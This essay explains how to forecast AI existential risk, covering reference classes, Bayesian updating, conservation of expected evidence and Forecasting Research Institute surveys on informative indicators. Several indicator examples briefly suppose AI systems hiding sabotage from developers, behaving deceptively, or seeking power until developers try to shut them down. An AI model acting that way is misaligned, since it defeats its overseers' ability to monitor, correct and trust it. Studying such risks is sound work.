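The inductive route uses how often an outcome followed similar past events, known as a reference class. No AI transition has happened yet, so forecasters have to choose a substitute, and the choice largely determines the answer. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one to the number of past occurrences, then divides by the number of cases plus two. If the reference class is the agricultural and industrial revolutions, neither of which wiped out humanity, the rule gives a 25% chance of extinction. If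 it is 100 important inventions, the rule gives about 1%. No reference class can contain a case of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

Forecasters can sometimes deduce a probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they use a known asteroid's orbit and the laws of physics to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. No theory of AI or society allows a similar calculation. Some analysts divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, but the result is very sensitive to the numbers they choose. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 80% give 26%. Dividing the path this way shows where two analysts disagree, but they still have to estimate the probability of each step by some other method.

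That leaves subjective judgement. Good forecasters make useful subjective estimates about elections and wars, and others can check their records on similar questions. Nobody has such a record on extinction, and participants' short-run accuracy in the existential-risk tournament was almost uncorrelated with their long-run views.

Even more skilful forecasters would have no frequency data. But this doesn't show that every estimate is as bad as ignorance, partly because ignorance doesn't imply any particular probability. Someone who refuses to judge the evidence and puts the chance of extinction at 50% is still making an alarming claim. If she instead divides the future into good, bad and mixed outcomes, still without judging the evidence, she would give each 33%.

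### Can policy do without probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might be one. This approach works well for measures with several benefits and few drawbacks, but governments also have to decide about measures with serious drawbacks, such as delaying a technology that could cure diseases.

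A common reply is that every such decision implies a probability. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost 200 units. If the original chance is *p*, the policy is worth adopting when

0.1 × *p* × 200 > 1

which means that *p* must be above 5%. A minister who weighs only these costs and benefits acts as if the risk is above 5% when she adopts the policy, and below 5% when she rejects it. She doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 40%.

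The reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the risk is above or below a threshold, and the threshold changes with the other figures. If the loss from the catastrophe were 2,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. The minister might also reject the policy because it is illegal or unfair, whatever she thinks about the risk. Even when a choice does imply a probability, that probability may be unreliable.

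Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time, defends using probabilities for unique and rare events, including in policy, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. The objection is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify those policies, it is hard to see how anyone can know that the policies would increase it.

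### Saying how firm an estimate is

People who distrust precise figures often prefer a range or a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that this throws information away. If your best guess is 0.37, he thinks you should say so and then say how resilient it is, meaning how much you expect it to change. You might add that another hour's thought could move it up or down by a factor of two, or that you think its standard error is about 0.1.

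Suppose one engineer has seen a machine fail once in 10 tests, and another has seen a different machine fail 100 times in 1,000. Both estimate a 10% failure rate. If the next test of each machine is also a failure, the first engineer's estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, while the second's rises only to 101 in 1,001, or about 10.1%. A listener who hears only "10%" or "unlikely" can't tell how much evidence is behind the estimate.

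Lewis's approach suits AI forecasts well because it lets a forecaster give a usable number without pretending to know more than she does. For the minister with the 5% threshold, "10%, but next year's evidence could easily halve or double it" is more useful than "somewhere between 1% and 20%". The first statement supports adopting the policy now, but it also shows that waiting for more evidence may be worthwhile.

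There are two drawbacks. Listeners tend to assume that anyone who quotes a figure like 12.4% is an expert, and they may forget the qualification that came with it. Forecasters also have to say what their estimate is resilient to. Someone who has thought about AI for years may not expect another hour of thought to change her estimate, yet still doubt that it is within a factor of ten of what an ideally informed forecaster would say. Stubbornness can also look like resilience. The two sides in the existential-risk tournament barely changed their estimates, though they can't both have been right.

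### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of an AI catastrophe could lead people to prevent it, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented failures or the danger was exaggerated.

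Suppose there is a 40% chance of catastrophe if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to reduce the real risk by 0.6 points. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the risk falls to 16% and her forecast is much too high. She can get around this by working out how people will react. The forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

*f* = 40% − 0.6 × *f*

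so she should publish 25%.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, because publishing it changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 40% if a government does nothing and 5% if it introduces strict rules, and the government introduces them only if the published forecast is 20% or higher. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, and any forecast of 20% or more is too high, so even a forecaster who understood AI and the government perfectly could not publish a correct one.

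Forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a government believes a rival country will soon build dangerous AI, it may rush to build its own first and take the risks it feared its rival would take.

The forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by making her forecasts conditional. She can say that the risk is 40% without strict rules and 5% with them, and neither statement becomes false when the government reacts. Readers can also see how much she expects the rules to reduce the risk, which they couldn't learn from a single figure. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other. If the government introduces the rules and no catastrophe happens, the 40% figure may have been accurate, too high or too low.

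## How far should a new development move a forecast?

Under Bayes' rule, how far a development should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which a forecaster can estimate in advance. If her probabilities are consistent, their changes over time also follow rules. If the changes break those rules, at least one of her probabilities is wrong, though following the rules doesn't make a forecast accurate.

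### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a bad long-run outcome at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident this year, and she would raise her figure to 40% if one happened. These numbers already determine what she should think if the year passes without one:

20% = (30% × 40%) + (70% × *x*)

so *x* is about 11%. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule its name. For a hypothesis *H* and possible evidence *E*,

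P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Her probability today, on the left side, equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after looking, on the right, each weighted by how likely she is to end up with it. The rule holds because whenever *H* is true, *E* is either true or false.

Her figures also imply that an incident this year is 60% likely if the world is headed for a bad outcome and 22.5% likely if it isn't. The ratio of the two, about 2.7, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong she thinks the evidence is.

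Many people find incidents alarming but treat quiet years as uninformative. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a bad outcome at 20% and the chance of an incident this year at 30%. If she would go to 40% after an incident and stay at 20% otherwise, her later forecast would average 26%. She should either say 26% now or react less to an incident.

The mistake compounds. Suppose the next ten years bring three incidents, and the chances of 60% and 22.5% apply independently in each year. Starting from 20%, she could end up in very different places:

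| How she treats the ten years | Final probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Counts the incidents and ignores the quiet years | 83% |
| Counts both | 4% |
| Counts the quiet years and explains the incidents away | 0.2% |

Counting both lowers her estimate because three incidents is much closer to the two or so she expected without a bad outcome than to the six or so she expected on the way to one.

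Yudkowsky's historical example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which accusers took both fear and calm in an imprisoned woman as proof of guilt. People can reason similarly about AI news. If delaying a model would suggest that a laboratory's systems are dangerous, releasing it on schedule has to be at least slightly reassuring. An observer who would find either decision alarming should have been more worried before the laboratory decided.

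### Expecting to be more worried later

A consistent forecaster can often predict which way her forecast will move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. But it would rise by only one point, and the 1% chance that it falls from 99% to zero exactly balances the 99% chance of that small rise.

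Carlsmith is interested in people who become much more worried about AI whenever a better model appears, even though they expected better models. He uses GPT-6, which in 2023 was still hypothetical. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your overall figure should be

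(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

Before GPT-6 is released, though, you might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise your forecast only to 20%, which makes your current overall forecast 18%. Then GPT-6 turns out to be scary, as you expected, and your forecast rises to 50%.

Someone could in principle make money from this inconsistency by buying a ticket from you that pays $100 in a catastrophe. Today, you expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, so you agree to sell it for $30 in that case. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, you think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

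Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

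Carlsmith thinks gut feelings respond to what people can see, while arguments about future AI are abstract. Young men going to war might have agreed that the trenches would be terrible without feeling it until they got there. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but using the new ones still surprised him. He also felt more likely to be living in a simulation after reading about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. The experiment gave him almost no new information, because he would already have given a very high chance that someone would build such a thing.

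All this assumes that the later feeling is the better guide. Expecting to overreact is no reason to be more worried today. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she'll think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate now. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later feeling is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have more data, and he would also defer to a future self who turned out to be less afraid.

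### Limits on how much more worried you can expect to become

If someone trusts her later judgement, the chance that her probability will ever reach *k* times its present value can be at most 1/*k*. Suppose she is at 1% and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will one day be at 10%. Those cases alone contribute 3% to the average of her possible later probabilities, so she should already be at 3% or more.

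A consistent forecaster who starts near 0% or 100% must think a large later change unlikely. In the existential-risk tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. Someone who shares the superforecasters' median can give at most a 13% chance to ever reaching 3%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99% or below.

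Some people with low estimates should still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe may become more worried when it arrives, before she learns whether it is safe.

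This can't justify a large jump. The missing sign raises your estimate only from 8% to 10%, so if yours is at 50%, something else must have changed your mind. The example also assumes you can't hear from a distance how big the waterfall is. If early AI systems show whether later ones will be safe, someone who is right to be optimistic should probably lower her estimate of the risk over time.

Carlsmith admits that real people don't have complete lists of their possible future beliefs. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. She has made her estimate ten billion times higher without any astonishing evidence, because she never had a precise number in mind. Carlsmith's own worry about AI also varies from day to day, perhaps because nobody can think about all the evidence at once.

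He warns against defending an old number just to be consistent. If a sceptic at 0.00002% sees good reasons to be at 20%, she should move to 20% and say she was wrong before. A broken rule shows that the old and new estimates are inconsistent, but not which one to give up.

### How much movement is normal?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn conservation of expected evidence into a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the news meant. They compare two quantities, where *p* is the forecaster's probability:

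movement = the sum of (new *p* − old *p*)² over all her changes

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In other words, she should change her mind only as much as she learns. For a single change from *p* to *q*,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

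By conservation of expected evidence, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side averages zero.

We can check this with the forecaster who is waiting for an incident. She has a 30% chance of moving up 20 points and a 70% chance of moving down about 8.6, so her expected movement (the average squared change) is 0.017. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and will average 0.143 afterwards, a fall of the same 0.017.

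Someone who starts at 10% and will eventually know the answer has an initial uncertainty of 0.09, so she should expect a total movement of 0.09. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her forecast, so this equals nine moves of ten percentage points (0.01 each) or 900 moves of one point (0.0001 each).

The 0.09 is an average, and individual cases can be far from it. If the forecaster learned the answer all at once, she would have a 90% chance of dropping to zero, a movement of 0.01, and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.81. One person's record on one question therefore proves little. Augenblick and Rabin show that a consistent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 1.64. That cutoff is high, equal to 164 ten-point moves, and they think the true one is lower. Very small movement on one question can't show inconsistency, because the forecaster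 may have drifted slowly towards the answer she expected.

### Over-reaction and under-reaction

Luck should mostly even out over many forecasts. If total movement is clearly larger than the total fall in uncertainty, the forecasters probably over-reacted to news or gave too little weight to what they already knew. If it is clearly smaller, they probably under-reacted or clung to their earlier views. The formula for a single change explains why, since movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when a forecast goes back towards 50%, as it tends to after someone has gone too far.

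The test also works before anyone knows the outcome, so it is useful for forecasts about transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster goes from 10% to 20% and back five times in five years. Her movement is 0.10, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen. She may have been unlucky, but if most of her colleagues' records look the same, they are reacting too strongly to the news.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. The volunteers earned money for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful.

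Prices for sports matches on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much, or about 1% excluding the smallest trades. Trading may cancel out some of the over-reaction by individual traders. But Betfair's record is little reason to trust the swings in a play-money market on the fate of humanity, because Betfair has far more traders and they bet real money.

A group can also pass the test and still be badly wrong. Someone who starts from a mistaken probability and then updates consistently will usually pass, and so will someone who never hears an important piece of news.

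Over-reaction and under-reaction can also cancel out in an average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs and finds that their views follow the latest signals without settling. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about the long-run outcome, so people who follow it every day are more likely to over-react than under-react.

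It helps to know how little weak evidence should do. The table gives the new probability of a bad outcome for several likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 83% |
| 20 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

### When a single event is dramatic

Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that even a disaster should often change a forecast very little. Suppose that before COVID-19 you were evenly split between two theories, one putting the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Your overall estimate would be about 21%. For the next decade, it should rise to about 27.5% if you learn that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, or fall to about 20% if you learn that it didn't. A person who would ban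 dangerous virus research at 27.5% would probably want to ban it at 20% too.

Alexander does allow a big update if the event seemed almost impossible beforehand, or if it exposes a flaw in how you thought the world worked. Dramatic events can also help a policy's existing supporters organise, even when those supporters learn little from them.

Alexander's small update depends on the theories he chose. If the second theory had put the chance at 1% instead of 10%, a leak would have raised the overall estimate from 17% to 32%. You learn more from a single event when you are less sure of the underlying rate. There have been over a hundred mass shootings, which are another of his examples, so one more should hardly change an estimate of how often they happen. Advanced AI has a much shorter history, so a serious incident can reasonably move a forecast further, but only if the forecaster was unsure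 how often to expect one.

### Two reports of the same thing

Suppose two newspapers report that an AI system hid sabotage from its developers. Each newspaper has a 60% chance of publishing such a report this year if the world is headed for a bad outcome and a 20% chance otherwise, so either report alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. A forecaster who gives a bad outcome a 10% chance should raise that to 25% after the first report. How far the second report should move her forecast depends on where that newspaper got its story.

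| How the second newspaper works | Likelihood ratio of both reports together | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| It always investigates for itself | 9 | 50% |
| It copies the first newspaper half the time | 4 | 31% |
| It always copies the first newspaper | 3 | 25% |

The middle row takes a little more work. If the world is headed for a bad outcome, the first newspaper has a 60% chance of running the story. The second then runs it for certain if it is copying, and with a 60% chance if it is investigating. The chance of both reports is therefore

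0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48

Otherwise it is

0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

and 0.48 divided by 0.12 is 4. The second report multiplies the odds by only 4/3, when an independent one would have multiplied them by 3. A forecaster who treats the reports as independent ends up at 50% when she should be at 31%.

Reports provide overlapping evidence when several experts base their warnings on one experiment, or when new models do well on several similar benchmarks. Counting the reports is less useful than asking how likely the later ones were, given the earlier ones, in a world where AI turns out well and in one where it turns out badly.

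### Evidence that someone has already selected

Newspapers rarely report that an AI system worked as intended. Suppose companies put 1,000 systems into use in a year, and each has a 1% chance of failing seriously if developers are careful and a 3% chance if they are careless. The chance of at least one failure is above 99.99% in both cases, so a story about one failure is almost no evidence of how careful developers are. The total number of failures is much better evidence. If failures are independent, a total of 28 would be tens of thousands of times more likely if developers were careless than if they were careful.

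Alexander uses sexual harassment as an example. If about 10% of people have harassed someone, a community of 10,000 probably contains about 1,000 harassers, so a news story about one of them should hardly change anyone's opinion of the community. When he checked which fields had the most harassment, he found that people's impressions were almost the reverse of the truth, because they relied on stories they had heard recently.

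A forecaster can partly correct for selection bias by asking how she heard about an event, and whether she would have heard if it had gone the other way. If she would hear about failures but not successes, she needs a count of all the cases, or at least a sample that doesn't depend on what is newsworthy.

### Choosing the hypothesis afterwards

Forecasters can also mislead themselves by deciding what counts as a warning sign only after something has happened. Suppose 20 unusual events could each look like a step towards catastrophe, and each has an independent 5% chance of occurring in a given year even if all is well. The chance that at least one occurs that year is 64%. Someone who picks a warning sign from whatever has occurred, and then treats it as a 5% event, will see what looks like strong evidence of danger in most years.

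Hypotheses tailored to the evidence have a similar problem. For example, an AI system causes an accident in a hospital, and someone suggests that AI systems are deliberately attacking hospitals. If accidents are equally likely in ten sectors, this theory makes a hospital ten times as likely a location as chance would. But before the accident, nobody had more reason to suspect an attack on hospitals than on banks, power stations or any other sector. The hospital theory therefore deserved only a tenth of the probability of the broader theory that AI systems are attacking one of the ten sectors. The two factors of ten cancel, so the accident's location is no evidence of an attack.

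Carlsmith once heard someone worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. He also complains that some worriers make no confident predictions before the catastrophe, except the ones they later want credit for. Optimists can do the same by calling each new incident the kind of small problem they always expected.

Writing predictions down first makes both habits much harder. Before a model's release or a safety test, a forecaster can record how likely she thinks each result is and the probability she would give a bad outcome after each. If the average of those later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, doesn't match her present forecast, she can correct her numbers before she sees the result and has a reason to prefer one of them.

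## Which near-term events would tell us most?

A near-term event is most informative if it could easily go either way and the result would greatly change a forecaster's view of the long-run outcome. By that standard, the most popular forecasting questions about AI are almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction. Even answers to the best questions researchers have found would remove only a small part of most forecasters' uncertainty.

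An indicator is an observable event or measurement that is more likely on the way to one outcome than to another. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for indicators of an AI catastrophe and measured how useful people expected them to be.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person to build a conditional tree, a diagram that starts with the person's current probability of an outcome and branches at each event that would change that probability. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, as defined in the existential-risk tournament.

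The interviews lasted about an hour and usually went as follows:

1. The interviewer explained conditional trees and offered $1,000 to anyone whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.
2. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and named the main forces behind it.
3. The interviewee listed events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability the most.
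4. The interviewee chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction on the assumption that it happened.
5. The interviewee repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070.

Some interviewees expected advanced AI so soon that these dates made little sense to them, so the interviewers let people choose their own. The interviewers also noticed that people preferred dramatic, unlikely events to duller, more likely ones.

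A team that included the interviewers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most with full resolution rules. One expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locked many people out of some important part of their lives and society responded badly. The finished question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have done at least one of five things, such as keeping at least 1% of the population from their money for a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

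The numbers make the question easier to settle, but they change its meaning. The question no longer includes the bad response, and it could resolve "yes" because of events that would worry nobody. For example, another of the five conditions is that AI restricts access to parts of the internet for more than 10% of a country's people for three months. Automated age checks on a few popular websites might meet that condition.

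### Measuring the value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her belief about another. If *U* is the final outcome and *c* is the candidate event,

VOI = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* | *c*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* | not *c*) ‖ P(*U*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from *p* to *q*, it is

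KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. She thinks a certain event is 20% likely, and she would go to 30% if it happened. Because her present forecast has to be the average of her possible later ones, she must go to 5% if it doesn't happen:

(10% − 20% × 30%) / 80% = 5%

Moving from 10% to 30% gives a divergence of 0.1537, and moving from 10% to 5% gives 0.0167. The value of information is therefore

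0.2 × 0.1537 + 0.8 × 0.0167 = 0.0441

That number means little until we compare it with the most she could possibly learn. An oracle that told her whether extinction will happen would remove all her uncertainty, which statisticians measure by entropy:

−(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9) = 0.3251

The event is worth about 13.6% of the maximum (0.0441 / 0.3251). Knowing whether it had happened would reduce her expected penalty under the log score by the same share, moving her expected score on the extinction question from −0.325 to −0.281.

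Expressing VOI as a share of its maximum lets us compare people with very different initial forecasts. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million can't expect any event to change her forecast much, so her raw VOI will always be tiny.

Events score higher on this measure when they balance probability and impact. Each row of this table describes an event for the same forecaster, who starts at 10%.

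| Chance of the event | Her forecast if it happens | Her forecast if it doesn't | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

She almost certainly won't see the event in the second row, though it would be terrifying. The event in the last row could easily happen, but it would barely matter to her.

### What the ratings showed

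Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues used those quick ratings, along with ratings from people who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts also took part, but each saw only a few questions, so four to six experts rated each question.

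For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .10). Two of the popular questions, on whether AI will generate a good full-length film and whether a language model will beat a top chess grandmaster, scored 0.00% of the maximum.

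Popular questions are easy to beat on informativeness, since people mostly choose them for their intrinsic interest. The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most of them had already been screened for informativeness, while the platform questions were selected only for popularity.

The table shows some of the ratings. "Risk multiple" is the average factor by which people said the event would change their probability of extinction.

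| Event | Superforecasters: share of maximum | Superforecasters: risk multiple | Experts: share of maximum | Experts: risk multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
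| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
| A leading developer's AI system behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 0.98% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 1.1 |
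| Spending on AI is high, but safety is hard and politicians neglect it, by 2070 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |

("Aligned" means that a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend.)

The superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, mostly looked for evidence that AI had caused actual harm. The experts, who averaged 16.8%, also found harm informative but cared much more about whether anyone had learned to align AI systems. On existing platforms, harms made up only 7% of the topic labels for AI questions and alignment only 12%, compared with 20% each for the interview questions.

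The experts also expected to learn far more from later events. On average, they rated questions due between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum, but those due by 2030 at only 0.63%. If they are right, the most useful evidence may come when little time is left to act on it, or after advanced AI has arrived.

Several events together can be more informative than any one of them. The superforecasters also gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of four events: the million deaths, the lockouts, the pathogens and the power-seeking. Their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

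### One event, opposite conclusions

VOI measures how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast, but not in which direction. The divergence is positive whether a probability rises or falls, so two people can find a question equally informative and draw opposite conclusions from the answer.

The last event in the table, no capable and aligned AI system existing by 2070, is an example. It would make the experts more worried on average, presumably because they picture powerful systems that nobody has aligned, but it would make the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI of any kind had arrived.

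Warning shots raise the same difficulty. A mass lockout would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought a lockout would make extinction more likely. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they may have doubted a lockout would provoke much of a response. In its other study, people with similar views said that a series of disasters that killed many people would lower their estimates, largely because they expected society to react.

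A forecaster who records her predictions in advance should therefore include which way she would make each update and why. She could also treat "a disaster followed by strict new rules" and "a disaster followed by nothing" as separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters' top question does roughly this by including the ineffective response.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The exact ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave the lockout question a 0.5% chance of resolving "yes", but said that a "yes" would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer rated the question at about 25% of the maximum, while the other seven ratings averaged only about 0.5% of the maximum. Without this person, the question would have dropped from second place to the middle of the list, and the advantage of the near-term interview questions over the popular ones would have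 shrunk from ninefold to about sixfold. One person's strong opinion also explains much of the top question's score. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey.

People also rated the near-term questions inconsistently over time. Most of the superforecasters rated them twice, about two months apart, and the correlation between their one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03. All of them rated the question about deep-learning revenue as worthless the first time, but it ranked second among the near-term questions in the longer survey. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, though much of that came from one question that scored very highly both times. Some questions had been reworded, and people may have learned something between surveys, but a correlation near zero suggests that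 the quick ratings of near-term questions were mostly noise.

That matters because the quick ratings helped decide which questions anyone examined properly. As a check, the researchers included a question about AI systems that buy goods on their own, picked at random from the near-term questions that both groups had rated in the bottom half. The experts ranked it second of the seven near-term questions they saw, so the 60 or so questions that the filter removed may well include better indicators.

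Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many participants at first gave figures for an event that implied a higher total chance of extinction than the one they had stated, and the survey prompted them to correct the figures. The corrected figures are consistent, but if the event happened, participants might not change their forecasts as they said they would.

Nobody has checked whether they do, though McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, years before any of the questions was due. They may have changed their minds because of recent events, or just because they had thought through the 16 combinations. Either way, people can change their estimates a lot for reasons that no list of indicators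 includes.

### Bringing the two sides together

An indicator can also help show why people disagree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It followed the existential-risk tournament, where months of argument had changed few minds.

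The project had 22 participants. The "concerned" group were 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The "sceptical" group were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes", meaning short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

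The final question covered both extinction and a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median probability of either outcome by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

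Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Failing to persuade an opponent isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, while about 41% said it was complicated.

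### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with a high value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people disagree now minus how much they should expect to disagree after learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but percentage points are easier to follow.

Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The table shows two possible questions.

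| | Both think the event is 50% likely | The expert says 80%, the sceptic 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's forecast if it happens / doesn't | 35% / 15% | 28% / 13% |
| Sceptic's forecast if it happens / doesn't | 1.9% / 0.1% | 3% / 0.5% |
| Gap if it happens / doesn't | 33.1 / 14.9 points | 25 / 12.5 points |
| Expected gap | 24 points | 18.75 points |

(For the second question, the expected gap uses a compromise probability of 50%, halfway between the two in terms of odds.)

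The first question would change both people's minds but has no value of discrimination. If two consistent forecasters agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, because each one's future forecast will, on average, equal their forecast today. The expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is, so that the answer surprises one of them more than the other.

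The sceptical and concerned groups mostly expected similar things by 2030, so near-term events can do little to settle their argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or 5.35%. Even if researchers found more questions this good, with independent answers, halving the gap would take about 13 of them.

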